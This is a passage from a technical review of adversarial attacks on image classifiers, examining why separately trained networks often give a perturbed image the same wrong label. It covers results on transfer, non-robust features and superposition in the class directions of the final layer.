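With ten classes, a second network that picked its wrong labels at random would match the source network on 11.1% of its mistakes. That baseline is too low if both networks favour the same class pairs. Tian and colleagues measured how their TRADES network's wrong labels for cats were distributed among the other classes. If two networks drew their wrong labels for cats independently in those proportions, they would agree on about 20% of the cats, which is the sum of the squared proportions. Agreement on individual images has to be well above that level to be evidence of anything beyond what is already in the confusion matrices.

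In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made adversarial images of handwritten digits to fool a deep network. They then tested the images on two shallow classifiers: softmax regression, which is linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular points. When an image fooled both the deep network and the shallow classifier, softmax regression gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

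*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes this agreement to deep networks behaving much like a linear classifier trained on the same data, whose weights hardly depend on which training images it receives. The linear classifier's higher agreement score fits this explanation. But the paper doesn't break the results down by digit, and if the attack made every classifier label most digits as 8s, that alone would make agreement high.

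Networks agree on a wrong label much less often when the attacker chooses that label in advance. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) took 100 ImageNet images that five networks all classified correctly, and chose a target label for each that was far in meaning from the true one. The network under attack always gave the target label, but the other networks gave it to between 0 and 4 of the 100 images. Untargeted attacks of similar strength fooled those other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

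When the images were made against four networks at once, the share that the fifth network assigned to the target class rose to between 11% and 46%, with somewhat larger perturbations. The attack has to find changes that work on all four networks, and those changes are more likely to work on another.

Liu and colleagues also moved a picture of an anemone fish in the direction that most quickly raised VGG-16's loss. All three ResNets first mislabeled it as "orange". Much further in that direction, the labels differed between networks, even among the ResNets. This is only one picture, but it suggests that networks agree more on the first wrong class than on the classes further out.

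### From different designs to near-identical copies

Waseda and colleagues used three image datasets with ten classes each: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For Fashion-MNIST they trained four simple architectures, two fully connected and two convolutional. For the other two they trained VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121.

The researchers trained each network design three times, twice from the same random starting weights and once from different ones. The two copies with the same starting weights differ only through chance events in training, such as the order of the pictures. The researchers also saved each source network at earlier epochs (passes through the training set) so they could test an image on earlier versions of the same network.

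The attacks were PGD with ten steps and the fast gradient method (FGM), which takes a single step. Both ran without a target and with a random target, on 2,000 test pictures that all the networks classified correctly. The perturbations had a maximum length of 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5.0 for STL-10, with colour values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of length 1.0 changes each value by about 4.6/255.

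To measure how similar two networks are, they compared the distances to their decision boundaries, a method they took from Tramèr and colleagues. For each picture x, one moves in the direction v that most quickly raises the source's loss and notes the distance d at which each network's label changes. The measure is the average gap between the two distances:

Dist(F₁, F₂) = (1/N) Σ | d(F₁, xᵢ) − d(F₂, xᵢ) |

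The measure compares how far a picture must be moved before each network changes its label, and averages the difference over all pictures. If the two distances are 0.4 and 0.5 for one picture and 0.6 and 1.2 for another, the result is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35. Waseda and colleagues averaged over 1,000 pictures. The measure does not record which wrong class each network switches to.

### How often the labels matched

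When an adversarial image fooled both networks, they usually gave it the same wrong label. In one targeted test on CIFAR-10, 676 images made against ResNet-18 also fooled VGG-16, which gave 426 of them (63%) the same wrong label as ResNet-18. Choosing at random among the nine wrong labels would produce a match 11.1% of the time, and shared class pairs might raise that to 20%.

Across second networks, the same-mistake ratio correlated positively with the fooled ratio (above 0.99) and negatively with the boundary distance (below −0.90). Waseda and colleagues take this as a sign that the tendency to make the same mistake is closely tied to transfer in general.

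The first correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fooled ratio includes same mistakes. Suppose four networks have fooled ratios of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and different mistakes account for 10, 12, 9 and 11 percentage points of these. The same-mistake ratios are then 20%, 38%, 61% and 79%, and their correlation with the fooled ratio is 0.999. Any set of networks in which different mistakes are few and fairly constant will have a similarly high correlation. The correlation with boundary distance has a related weakness, because distance predicts the fooled ratio, which consists mostly of same mistakes.

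The different mistakes are more surprising. On STL-10, with targeted FGM, the second network made a different mistake on about 20% of the images that had fooled the source, even when both networks had the same design and starting weights. A network also made different mistakes from its own earlier versions. In a map of the labels around one CIFAR-10 bird, two versions only 20 epochs apart gave different wrong answers in some areas.

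The 20% rate comes from an attack that pushes each picture towards a random class in a single large step. That step can easily end near a border between two wrong classes, where a slight difference between networks changes the predicted class, so the rate is not typical of every attack.

On CIFAR-10, larger perturbations led two networks to make the same mistake more often, but the share of different mistakes stayed about level or rose. Very small perturbations caused almost no mistakes in the second network. Images from DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, hardly ever fooled a second network and often failed to fool even the source network as it was 20 epochs earlier in training.

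### A hundred kinds of aircraft

With only ten classes, two networks may agree because there are few plausible wrong answers. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* adds a dataset of aircraft pictures whose 100 classes are variants such as the Boeing 737-700. If the second network's wrong label were random, it would match the source network's about 1% of the time.

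Untargeted attacks still often led both networks to make the same mistake. The share was lower with random targets. Among the images made against ResNet-18 that fooled VGG-16, the two networks' labels matched for 9.4% with FGM, 6.0% with PGD and 9.8% with MIM, a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next.

All three figures are several times the chance rate, but 1% is a lenient baseline here. When untargeted FGM led the two networks to different wrong labels, the labels tended to be variants from the same manufacturer. If each network independently picked at random from the same five related variants, they would agree 20% of the time, even if they had nothing more specific in common than which aircraft they treat as similar. This could explain the targeted results. The untargeted results are better evidence, provided that their rate is well above what such similarity would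 produce.

When two networks make different mistakes, their wrong labels can still be close to the original class. For example, if one network labeled an altered 737-700 as a 737-800 and another labeled it as a 737-600, they would disagree on the exact class, but both would have the right manufacturer. Targeted FGM caused more cases where the networks' different mistakes crossed between manufacturers.

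### The network's share and the attack's share

All these tests show one image to two networks. One can also attack each network separately and compare the labels. Jung, Akhtar and Hassan, in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* (2021), ran 16 untargeted attacks on four ImageNet networks with 1,000 pictures, which gave 64,000 images. The networks labelled 63 of the 64 altered versions of one picture of jeans "miniskirt" and the other "hoopskirt".

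For most pictures, unlike the jeans, the most common wrong label covered only a small part of the 64 results. Jung and colleagues found that the 16 attacks on a single network often led to the same label, with at least 15 agreeing for many pictures. They also found that a single attack usually led to different labels on the four networks. They conclude that the network influences the wrong label more than the attack does.

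In 52.2% of the results, the network gave the altered picture the label it had ranked second for the original. It chose the third-ranked label in 12.2%, the fourth in 5.8%, the fifth in 3.4% and a lower-ranked one in 21.6%. The attack failed in the other 4.7%. The second-ranked label depends only on the picture and the network, so an attack that mostly produces that label has little influence of its own on which wrong label appears.

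The choice of attacks favours this conclusion, because all 16 use gradients and many are variants of one another. On MobileNet, two versions of the basic iterative method gave the same label to 973 of the 1,000 pictures. On VGG16, a one-step attack and the Brendel–Bethge attack agreed on only 274. Failed attacks can't explain that gap, since both succeeded on at least about 95% of the pictures. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a distant image that the network already misclassifies and follows the boundary back towards the original, so it may well end up next to a different class. The choice of attack can therefore matter a good deal when the attacks search in very different ways.

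### Fragile features that networks share

If networks differ in their runner-up class, there must be another reason why one image so often leads two of them to the same label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace it to patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

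E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation δ that the budget permits:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the class, but a permitted perturbation can reverse which class it indicates. Suppose that ear shape and a faint fur texture both score +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that a permitted perturbation can change the ear score by 0.1 and the texture score by 1.5. An attacked cat then scores 0.9 on ears, which still indicates a cat, and −0.5 on texture, which indicates a dog. Ordinary training reinforces the use of both features and does not favor ear shape over texture.

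To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They then used targeted PGD to make the network classify each training picture as some other class t, with a perturbation of L2 norm at most 0.5, and labelled the altered picture t. A person would see clear pictures with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "deer". The researchers then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

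The experiment used two methods to choose the target class t. Under random relabelling, each picture got a random target. Under fixed relabelling, each picture got the class after its own in CIFAR-10's order, so cats became "deer", dogs "frog" and trucks "airplane". The experiment also used Restricted ImageNet, a dataset of nine broad animal groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
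|---|---|---|
| ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered pictures, random targets as labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered pictures, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks were trained only on images a person would call mislabelled, yet they did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups, so the accuracy depends heavily on dogs unless the test set was balanced across the groups.

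Fixed relabelling is the stricter test. An altered cat still looks like a cat to a person, but it is always labelled "deer". A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore call ordinary cats "deer" and misclassify nearly every test picture. Instead, the trained network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label to 16.2%. The perturbations that pushed other animals towards "cat" must have contained something that also occurs in real cats.

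Robust features could explain more of the result under random relabelling than under fixed relabelling. A small perturbation can add a trace of a robust feature, and with random labels nothing cancels it out. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 23.5% after random relabelling and 6.8% after fixed relabelling, compared with 10% for guessing. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the result under fixed relabelling.

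To connect the result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed set made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often adversarial images made against ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The same was true of targeted images, which counted as successful only if the network chose the target class. Five architectures are a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if images transfer when both networks use the same non-robust features.

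### From shared features to cats and dogs

If a perturbation adds features of "dog" and two networks both use those features, both will tend to classify the image as a dog. But the wrong classes in the experiment were chosen at random or by their position in a list, and the list-based scheme does not include the pairs cat↔dog, automobile↔truck or airplane↔ship. The result shows that a perturbation can carry features of whatever class the attacker wants, so it would explain cats misclassified as ships just as well as cats misclassified as dogs.

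Explaining why both networks mistake cats for dogs in particular also requires assuming that ordinary cat pictures already contain more of the fragile dog features than of the fragile ship features. A small perturbation could then change the label to "dog" but not to "ship", as with the toy classifier from the first section. A second network that learned the same features with similar weights would place the other classes in a similar order of distance from the picture. The assumption is plausible, since cats and dogs look alike and networks confuse them even without an attack, but the relabelling experiment does not test it.

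Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, which gave a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then kept only the training images that the network misclassified, 18,768 in all, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. The images themselves were unaltered. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. The images that the first network mistook for dogs, for example, evidently contained something that helped the second one recognise dogs.

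Wallace is more sceptical and concludes that the labels leak information about the network that produced them. In another test, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly. Good accuracy after such training shows that the pictures contain features the first network responds to, but those features need not reflect a likeness between the classes that a person would recognise.

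Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the leak in *Discussion and Author Responses* and argue that it supports their position. If a first network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that mistake. The association must be useful on real frogs, because otherwise the second network would gain nothing from it. This is a fair answer to the objection, and the example shows how a shared background could link two classes. However, neither side reports which class pairs the labels contained.

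*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) gives some support for the missing premise. It suggests that many non-robust features respond to small, visible parts of things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the data. If so, animals that look alike would also share non-robust features.

To test whether non-robust features are related to the features that an adversarially trained network uses, researchers trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance.

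On CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt with adversarially trained networks, accuracy was 21% to 23% after random relabelling. After a fixed relabelling, which rules out Goh's leak, it was only 11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 22% to 24%, against 11% for guessing. The link between fragile and visible features therefore seems real but rather weak on CIFAR-10, which supplies most of the cat–dog evidence.

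### Two wrong classes in one image

If two networks use the same features, it is easier to explain why they give an altered picture the same wrong label than why they give it different ones. Waseda and colleagues extend the idea by supposing that one altered picture can carry features of several wrong classes, which networks may weight differently. Suppose an altered picture of a cat has 3 units of dog features and 2 of frog features. A network that multiplies them by 1 and 0.5 gets 3 for "dog" and 1 for "frog", so it classifies the picture as a dog. A network that multiplies them by 0.5 and 1 gets 1.5 and 2, so it classifies the same picture as a frog.

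The supplement gives an example with two classes and 1,000 weak features, each only slightly related to the class. One linear classifier has weights that increase from the first feature to the last, and another has the same weights in reverse order. Both are more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs. If an attack reverses the first 500 features, the classifier that puts little weight on them is still right more than 90% of the time, while the other is right less than 10% of the time. Two equally accurate classifiers can thus react to the same perturbation in opposite ways. Because there are only two classes, however, the example can show an attack fooling one classifier and not the other, but it can't show two classifiers making different mistakes on the same input.

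For the main test, they built images meant to fool two networks in two different ways. Each picture got two random targets, t₁ for the first network and t₂ for the second, and the attack minimised the sum of the two losses:

minimise L( F₁(x′), t₁ ) + L( F₂(x′), t₂ ), with x′ within the budget

This worked for more than 90% of the images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, even when the two networks had the same design and starting weights. The researchers then ran Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling test twice, labelling every image t₁ the first time and t₂ the second. If new networks could learn from each set, the images had to contain useful features of both classes.

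The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on ordinary test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. "Copy" means a network with the same design and starting weights. (The values come from the supplement. A few of those for STL-10 differ by up to about a point in the main paper.)

| Collection and attacked pair | Labels t₁, new ResNet-18 | Labels t₁, new VGG-16 | Labels t₂, new ResNet-18 | Labels t₂, new VGG-16 |
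|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 51.3% | 53.9% | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-18 and copy | 50.1% | 54.1% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10: VGG-16 and copy | 63.5% | 68.8% | 11.0% | 73.1% |
| STL-10: ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 24.0% | 25.4% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| STL-10: ResNet-18 and copy | 18.6% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 32.4% |
| STL-10: VGG-16 and copy | 38.5% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.2% |

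On Fashion-MNIST the accuracies were between 62% and 83%. Nearly all the results were well above 10%, which supports the claim that one image can carry features of two wrong classes.

A ResNet-18 trained on labels aimed at a VGG-16 scored 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues write that every result beat chance, but a network guessing at random on 10,000 test pictures would often score that high. A new VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels reached 71.0%, so the images contained features that the ResNet-18 did not learn. The other low result, 11.0%, also came from a ResNet-18 trained on labels aimed at a VGG-16.

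This result could mean that the two designs use different features, as the theory requires, but it is at least as likely that two training runs went wrong. In other rows, a ResNet-18 learned labels aimed at a VGG-16 well, reaching 63.5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 50% on STL-10. Repeating the two suspect runs with new starting weights would show which explanation is right.

The images in this experiment also differ from the ones that raised the question, because they come from an attack that aims at two classes and so naturally adds features of both. An ordinary attack aims at only one network, and the second network might give another label because its own second-ranked class already scored close to its first. Waseda and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms and leave them to future work.

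If networks make different mistakes because of features that only some of them use, an attack on several networks at once should cause fewer such mistakes. One experiment tested this prediction by attacking 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random target classes, first on ResNet-18 alone and then on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 together, and showing the resulting images to VGG-16.

| Result | ResNet-18 alone | ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 |
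|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 not fooled | 414 | 1,988 |
| ResNet-18 fooled, VGG-16 unfooled | 3,910 | 1,954 |
| VGG-16 makes a different mistake | 250 | 216 |
| VGG-16 makes the same mistake | 426 | 842 |

Same mistakes nearly doubled, and their share of VGG-16's errors rose from 63% to 80%, so the joint attack clearly added features that VGG-16 shares. Different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but far fewer images fooled ResNet-18 in the second test. As a share of the images that did fool it, which is how the paper defines the ratio, different mistakes rose from 5.5% to 7.2%.

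### Images that fool only one network

If adversarial images always worked through shared features, it should be hard to find one that fools a single network and no other. It turns out to be easy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and used ten other ResNet18s with different starting weights as a check. At every step, the attack pushed the first network f towards the target t while keeping the ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the true class y:

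minimise L( f(x), t ) + average over i of L( fᵢ(x), y )

He then tested a newly trained ResNet18, which had not been used in the attack, on the images. He also repeated the fixed relabelling experiment, giving each class the label of the next. In the table, "correct label" and "shifted label" refer to predictions on ordinary pictures by a network trained on the relabelled images.

| Attack and budget | Target reached on attacked network | Target reached on new network | After training: correct label | After training: shifted label |
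|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled the network it targeted almost as often as PGD did, but its images hardly ever led another network to the same label. A new network trained on these images also learned nothing useful; when cats were labelled "deer", it learned to call cats "deer". Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features that networks share, but that mistakes peculiar to one network are also abundant.

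He adds a made-up task in which overfitting alone makes a classifier vulnerable to small changes in the image. The pictures are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value, but changes of 0.01 were enough to alter the output of a ResNet18 on almost every test picture after it had been trained until it memorised the wrong labels.

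Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial images depend on useful features, which means that fixing quirks in networks will not remove the problem. They also point out that the images that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks failed to learn useful features, as their theory predicts. The new images fall close to the trend they had found across five architectures, so the counterexample strengthens their case on transfer.

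Engstrom and colleagues' reply is weaker on Nakkiran's suggestion that PGD merely lets some features of the target class leak into the image. They answer that such a leak would be too faint, because their network learned the fragile features in preference to the visible ones (43.7% to 16.2%). In Nakkiran's own PGD test, with a budget of 8/255, the network favored the visible features instead (40.4% to 23.7%). The preference evidently depends on the set-up.

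For nearly every picture, Nakkiran's attack found a change within the budget that made the attacked network, but not a new network, choose the target class. With the same budgets, PGD found changes that also made the new network choose the target class for 52.1% or 82.5% of the pictures. How often two networks make the same mistake therefore depends partly on the attack.

### Making target labels transfer

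Choosing a better source network can also improve agreement. A source that relies less on its peculiar features should produce images whose labels carry over to other networks, as Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They compared ResNet50s with standard training and with adversarial training against perturbations of various lengths. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with random targets, taking 300 steps to raise the target's logit within a budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks gave the target label.

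| Network tested | Standard source | Source trained with a budget of 0.1 | Source trained with a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A little adversarial training of the source network nearly doubled the attack success rate on VGG16 and raised it more than eightfold on the vision transformer ViT. On the convolutional networks, success peaked when the source was trained with a perturbation budget of about 0.1, then fell at larger budgets. Springer and colleagues suspect that highly robust networks do not use many of the fragile features that standard networks use, so attacks on them leave those features unchanged. When the tested network was also adversarially trained, a more robust source worked better. This is consistent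 with Awad and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer strongly between adversarially trained networks.

The attack method also affects how often target labels transfer. When the images were made with a standard source network and the usual loss, VGG16 assigned the target label to only 9.6% of them, compared with 40.0% for the loss that raises the target's logit. Liu and colleagues had found rates of only 0 to 4% in 2016, so target labels failed to transfer in that early work partly because the attacks were weaker.

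Springer and colleagues tested whether the networks shared many features or only a few by altering pictures until the source's last layer before the logits responded to them as it did to a chosen picture of another class. They then measured how similar the altered and chosen pictures were in the last layer of other networks, where 1 means the same direction. With a standard source, the average similarity was 0.33 in VGG16 and 0.07 in ViT. With a source trained at a budget of 0.1, it was 0.53 and 0.20, and at a budget of 5 it fell back to 0.33 and 0.09. Within each network, the similarity rose and fell with the success of the attacks, but the values can't be compared between VGG16 and ViT because unrelated pictures may already be more similar in one network than in the other.

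Standard networks of different designs may therefore share few features, even when they give an image the same wrong label. A few shared, easily changed features could be enough to decide the label.

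## How the arrangement of classes inside a network shapes attacks

Shared fragile features can explain why two networks agree on a wrong label, but not why an altered cat image is classified as a dog more often than as a ship. One possible reason is that training places the cat and dog classes close together in every network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how far this arrangement determines what attacks do. The arrangement predicted attacks well when the network had only two dimensions for ten classes, and poorly when it had as many dimensions as classes. In the second case, the CIFAR-10 classes were almost equally far apart, so no pair was much closer than the others.

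### Directions that overlap

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier with logits z_k = w_k·h, where h is a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Each vector w_k points in the direction of more evidence for class k.

If all the arrows are at right angles to one another, more evidence for one class leaves the other logits unchanged. But a space with m dimensions has room for only m such arrows. A network that represents more than m features, which can be classes, textures or anything else, has to let some arrows overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Stevinson and colleagues use a definition with three conditions: the features outnumber the dimensions, at least two of their directions are not at right angles, and one can still recover roughly how strongly each feature is present.

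The price of superposition is interference. Suppose that each feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and a strength a_i, and that h is the sum of all the a_i v_i. Reading off feature j then gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i·v_j)

The reading for a feature is the feature's own strength plus what leaks in from other features. If the cat and dog directions have a dot product of 0.6, a cat feature of strength 1 adds 0.6 to the reading for "dog". This does little harm on ordinary pictures, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that ordinary pictures never contain, so that the leaks add up.

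ResNet-18 sorts images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes using a 512-dimensional vector, so its class directions have to overlap. Most networks have more than enough dimensions to keep the ten classes of CIFAR-10 from overlapping, so Stevinson and colleagues had to create a shortage of dimensions to study overlap on that dataset.

### The best perturbation from one class to another

They began with an artificial task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence in total. A matrix W_e compresses the input x into a smaller number of dimensions, h = W_e x, and the last layer turns h into logits. Suppose the true class is j and the attacker wants k. A perturbation δ changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the gap between the two logits by

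(w_k − w_j)·W_e δ = δ·W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j), so that is the best direction for the perturbation.

The distance formula for linear classifiers in the first section follows from the same reasoning, and it holds whether or not the class directions overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore cautions that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

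What overlap changes is the set of inputs that an attack can use. In the trained networks, W_e sent the evidence for each class i in nearly the same direction as w_i. The best attack therefore changes that evidence in proportion to w_i·(w_k − w_j). If the directions are at right angles, this is zero for every class except j and k. If they overlap, an attack that turns a cat into a dog also changes the evidence for frogs and ships, as in this made-up example with four classes in two dimensions:

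| Class | Direction | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| frog | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | +0.22 | 0.22 | −0.62 | −0.15 |
| ship | (0, −1) | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.66 |

The input still contains far more evidence for "cat" than for "dog", but the network now classifies it as "dog". The largest changes are to the evidence for "frog" and "ship". Without those two changes, the cat logit would be 1.26 and the dog logit 0.98, so the network would still classify the input as "cat".

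PGD found almost the same perturbations as the formula. Their average cosine was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored 0.00. When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its class directions at right angles, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input, because the only way to change the answer was to change which class really had the most evidence. When the researchers forced a single class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

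Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An earlier version of their paper gives a counterexample, a network trained on modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face. The network computed sums using waves of a few frequencies, which it represented at right angles to one another, without superposition. Small perturbations still fooled it, but none worked on networks that had learned other frequencies.

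### Correlated data and transfer

If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the dot products are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Two networks that arrange their classes the same way should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. To test this, the researchers varied how strongly the evidence for different classes was correlated in the training data, then compared networks that started from different random weights.

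| Correlations in the data | Similarity of the arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.17 to 0.18 | 5% |
| between pairs of classes | 0.25 to 0.47 | 33% |
| among all classes | 0.80 to 0.92 | 98% |

Correlations make some arrangements of the classes better than others, so separate training runs end up with similar ones. Without correlations, the classes are interchangeable, and training gives each network its own arrangement.

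This is a simple explanation of transfer. On this account, the data influences class pairs by determining which classes become neighbours. However, the task is linear and its correlations are known, whereas the evidence for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph does not come already separated.

### Bottlenecks in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used a ResNet-50 for STL-10 because its 5,000 labelled pictures were too few to train a transformer from scratch. They inserted a bottleneck, a layer that passes on only a few numbers, just before the logits. For CIFAR-10, the bottleneck passed on 2, 3, 5 or 10 numbers.

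For each successful attack, they computed two profiles across the classes, one from the movement of h relative to the class directions and the other from the perturbation of the image itself. A high correlation between the profiles means that the arrangement of the classes predicts the attack's structure. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, including those for two other designs. An MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches, like a vision transformer, but processes them with simpler layers. The accuracies are for the transformer, which they attacked with a budget of 2/255.

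| Bottleneck width | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation, transformer | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The correlation falls in every column as the width increases, though less steeply with stronger attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the transformer's correlation fell from 0.78 at a width of two to 0.30 at a width of ten. On CIFAR-100, at a budget of 2/255, it fell from 0.61 at a width of 20 to 0.34 at a width of 100. Part of the effect may be mechanical, because at a width of two, only two numbers determine all ten logits, so the profiles can't differ much.

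Stevinson and colleagues left the true class and the attack's final class out of the profiles, so on CIFAR-10 each correlation describes only the other eight classes and does not show which wrong label an attack produces. They also do not report how often attacks caused cats to be misclassified as dogs, or give counts for any other class pair.

The accuracies under attack do not fit the theory well. A wider bottleneck greatly reduces interference, yet the transformer remained almost as easy to fool. It kept 20% of its normal accuracy under attack at a width of two, and only 15% at a width of ten. Stevinson and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on pictures with ordinary distortions rose and fell with normal accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack hardly changed. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a symptom of a weak network. That is reasonable, but the same results suggest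 that most of the vulnerability at a width of ten comes from something other than crowding in the last layer.

An earlier version of the experiment, which added the bottleneck to an already trained transformer and trained only the new layers, gave the result that the theory predicts. Under attacks with a budget of 0.01, the network with a two-dimensional bottleneck kept 61.7% of its normal accuracy and the one with a ten-dimensional bottleneck kept 81.8%. The advantage of the wider bottleneck disappeared when the whole network was trained together, possibly because the earlier layers could adapt to the bottleneck.

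Networks trained from different random starting weights arrange the classes in similar ways. The similarity of their class directions ranged from 0.80 to 0.99, and the cat direction lay closer to "dog" than to most others. This could help explain why separately trained copies of a network favour the same wrong labels. It can't yet explain why different designs do, because the researchers repeated the bottleneck tests on the ResNet-50 and the MLP-Mixer but didn't compare the arrangements across designs.

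They suspect that the arrangement follows the mistakes a network makes on ordinary pictures. To check, they took a vision transformer already trained on more than 14 million ImageNet pictures, trained it further on CIFAR-10 and added the bottleneck. It classified nearly every ordinary picture correctly. Its classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random from run to run. The closeness of "cat" and "dog" in the weaker networks therefore seems to result from the difficulty of telling them apart rather than being an independent cause of it. A next step would be to attack the stronger network and count which pairs of classes it confuses. If it still mistook cats for dogs under attack, the order of its class directions could not be the reason.

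### Interference in standard and robust networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them a network packed into each dimension, and the more damage an attack did. However, vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

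They then trained similar networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs. Of the two networks they compared most closely, the standard one had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Across the range of networks, adversarial training reduced the packing but largely preserved the shape of the arrangement. If this also held for the classes of an image network, adversarial training would move neighbouring classes apart without giving them new neighbours. That would fit the persistence of the cat↔dog pair in the 17 networks trained to resist attack. But the toy features are all alike, so the experiment has no equivalent of two animals that resemble each other.

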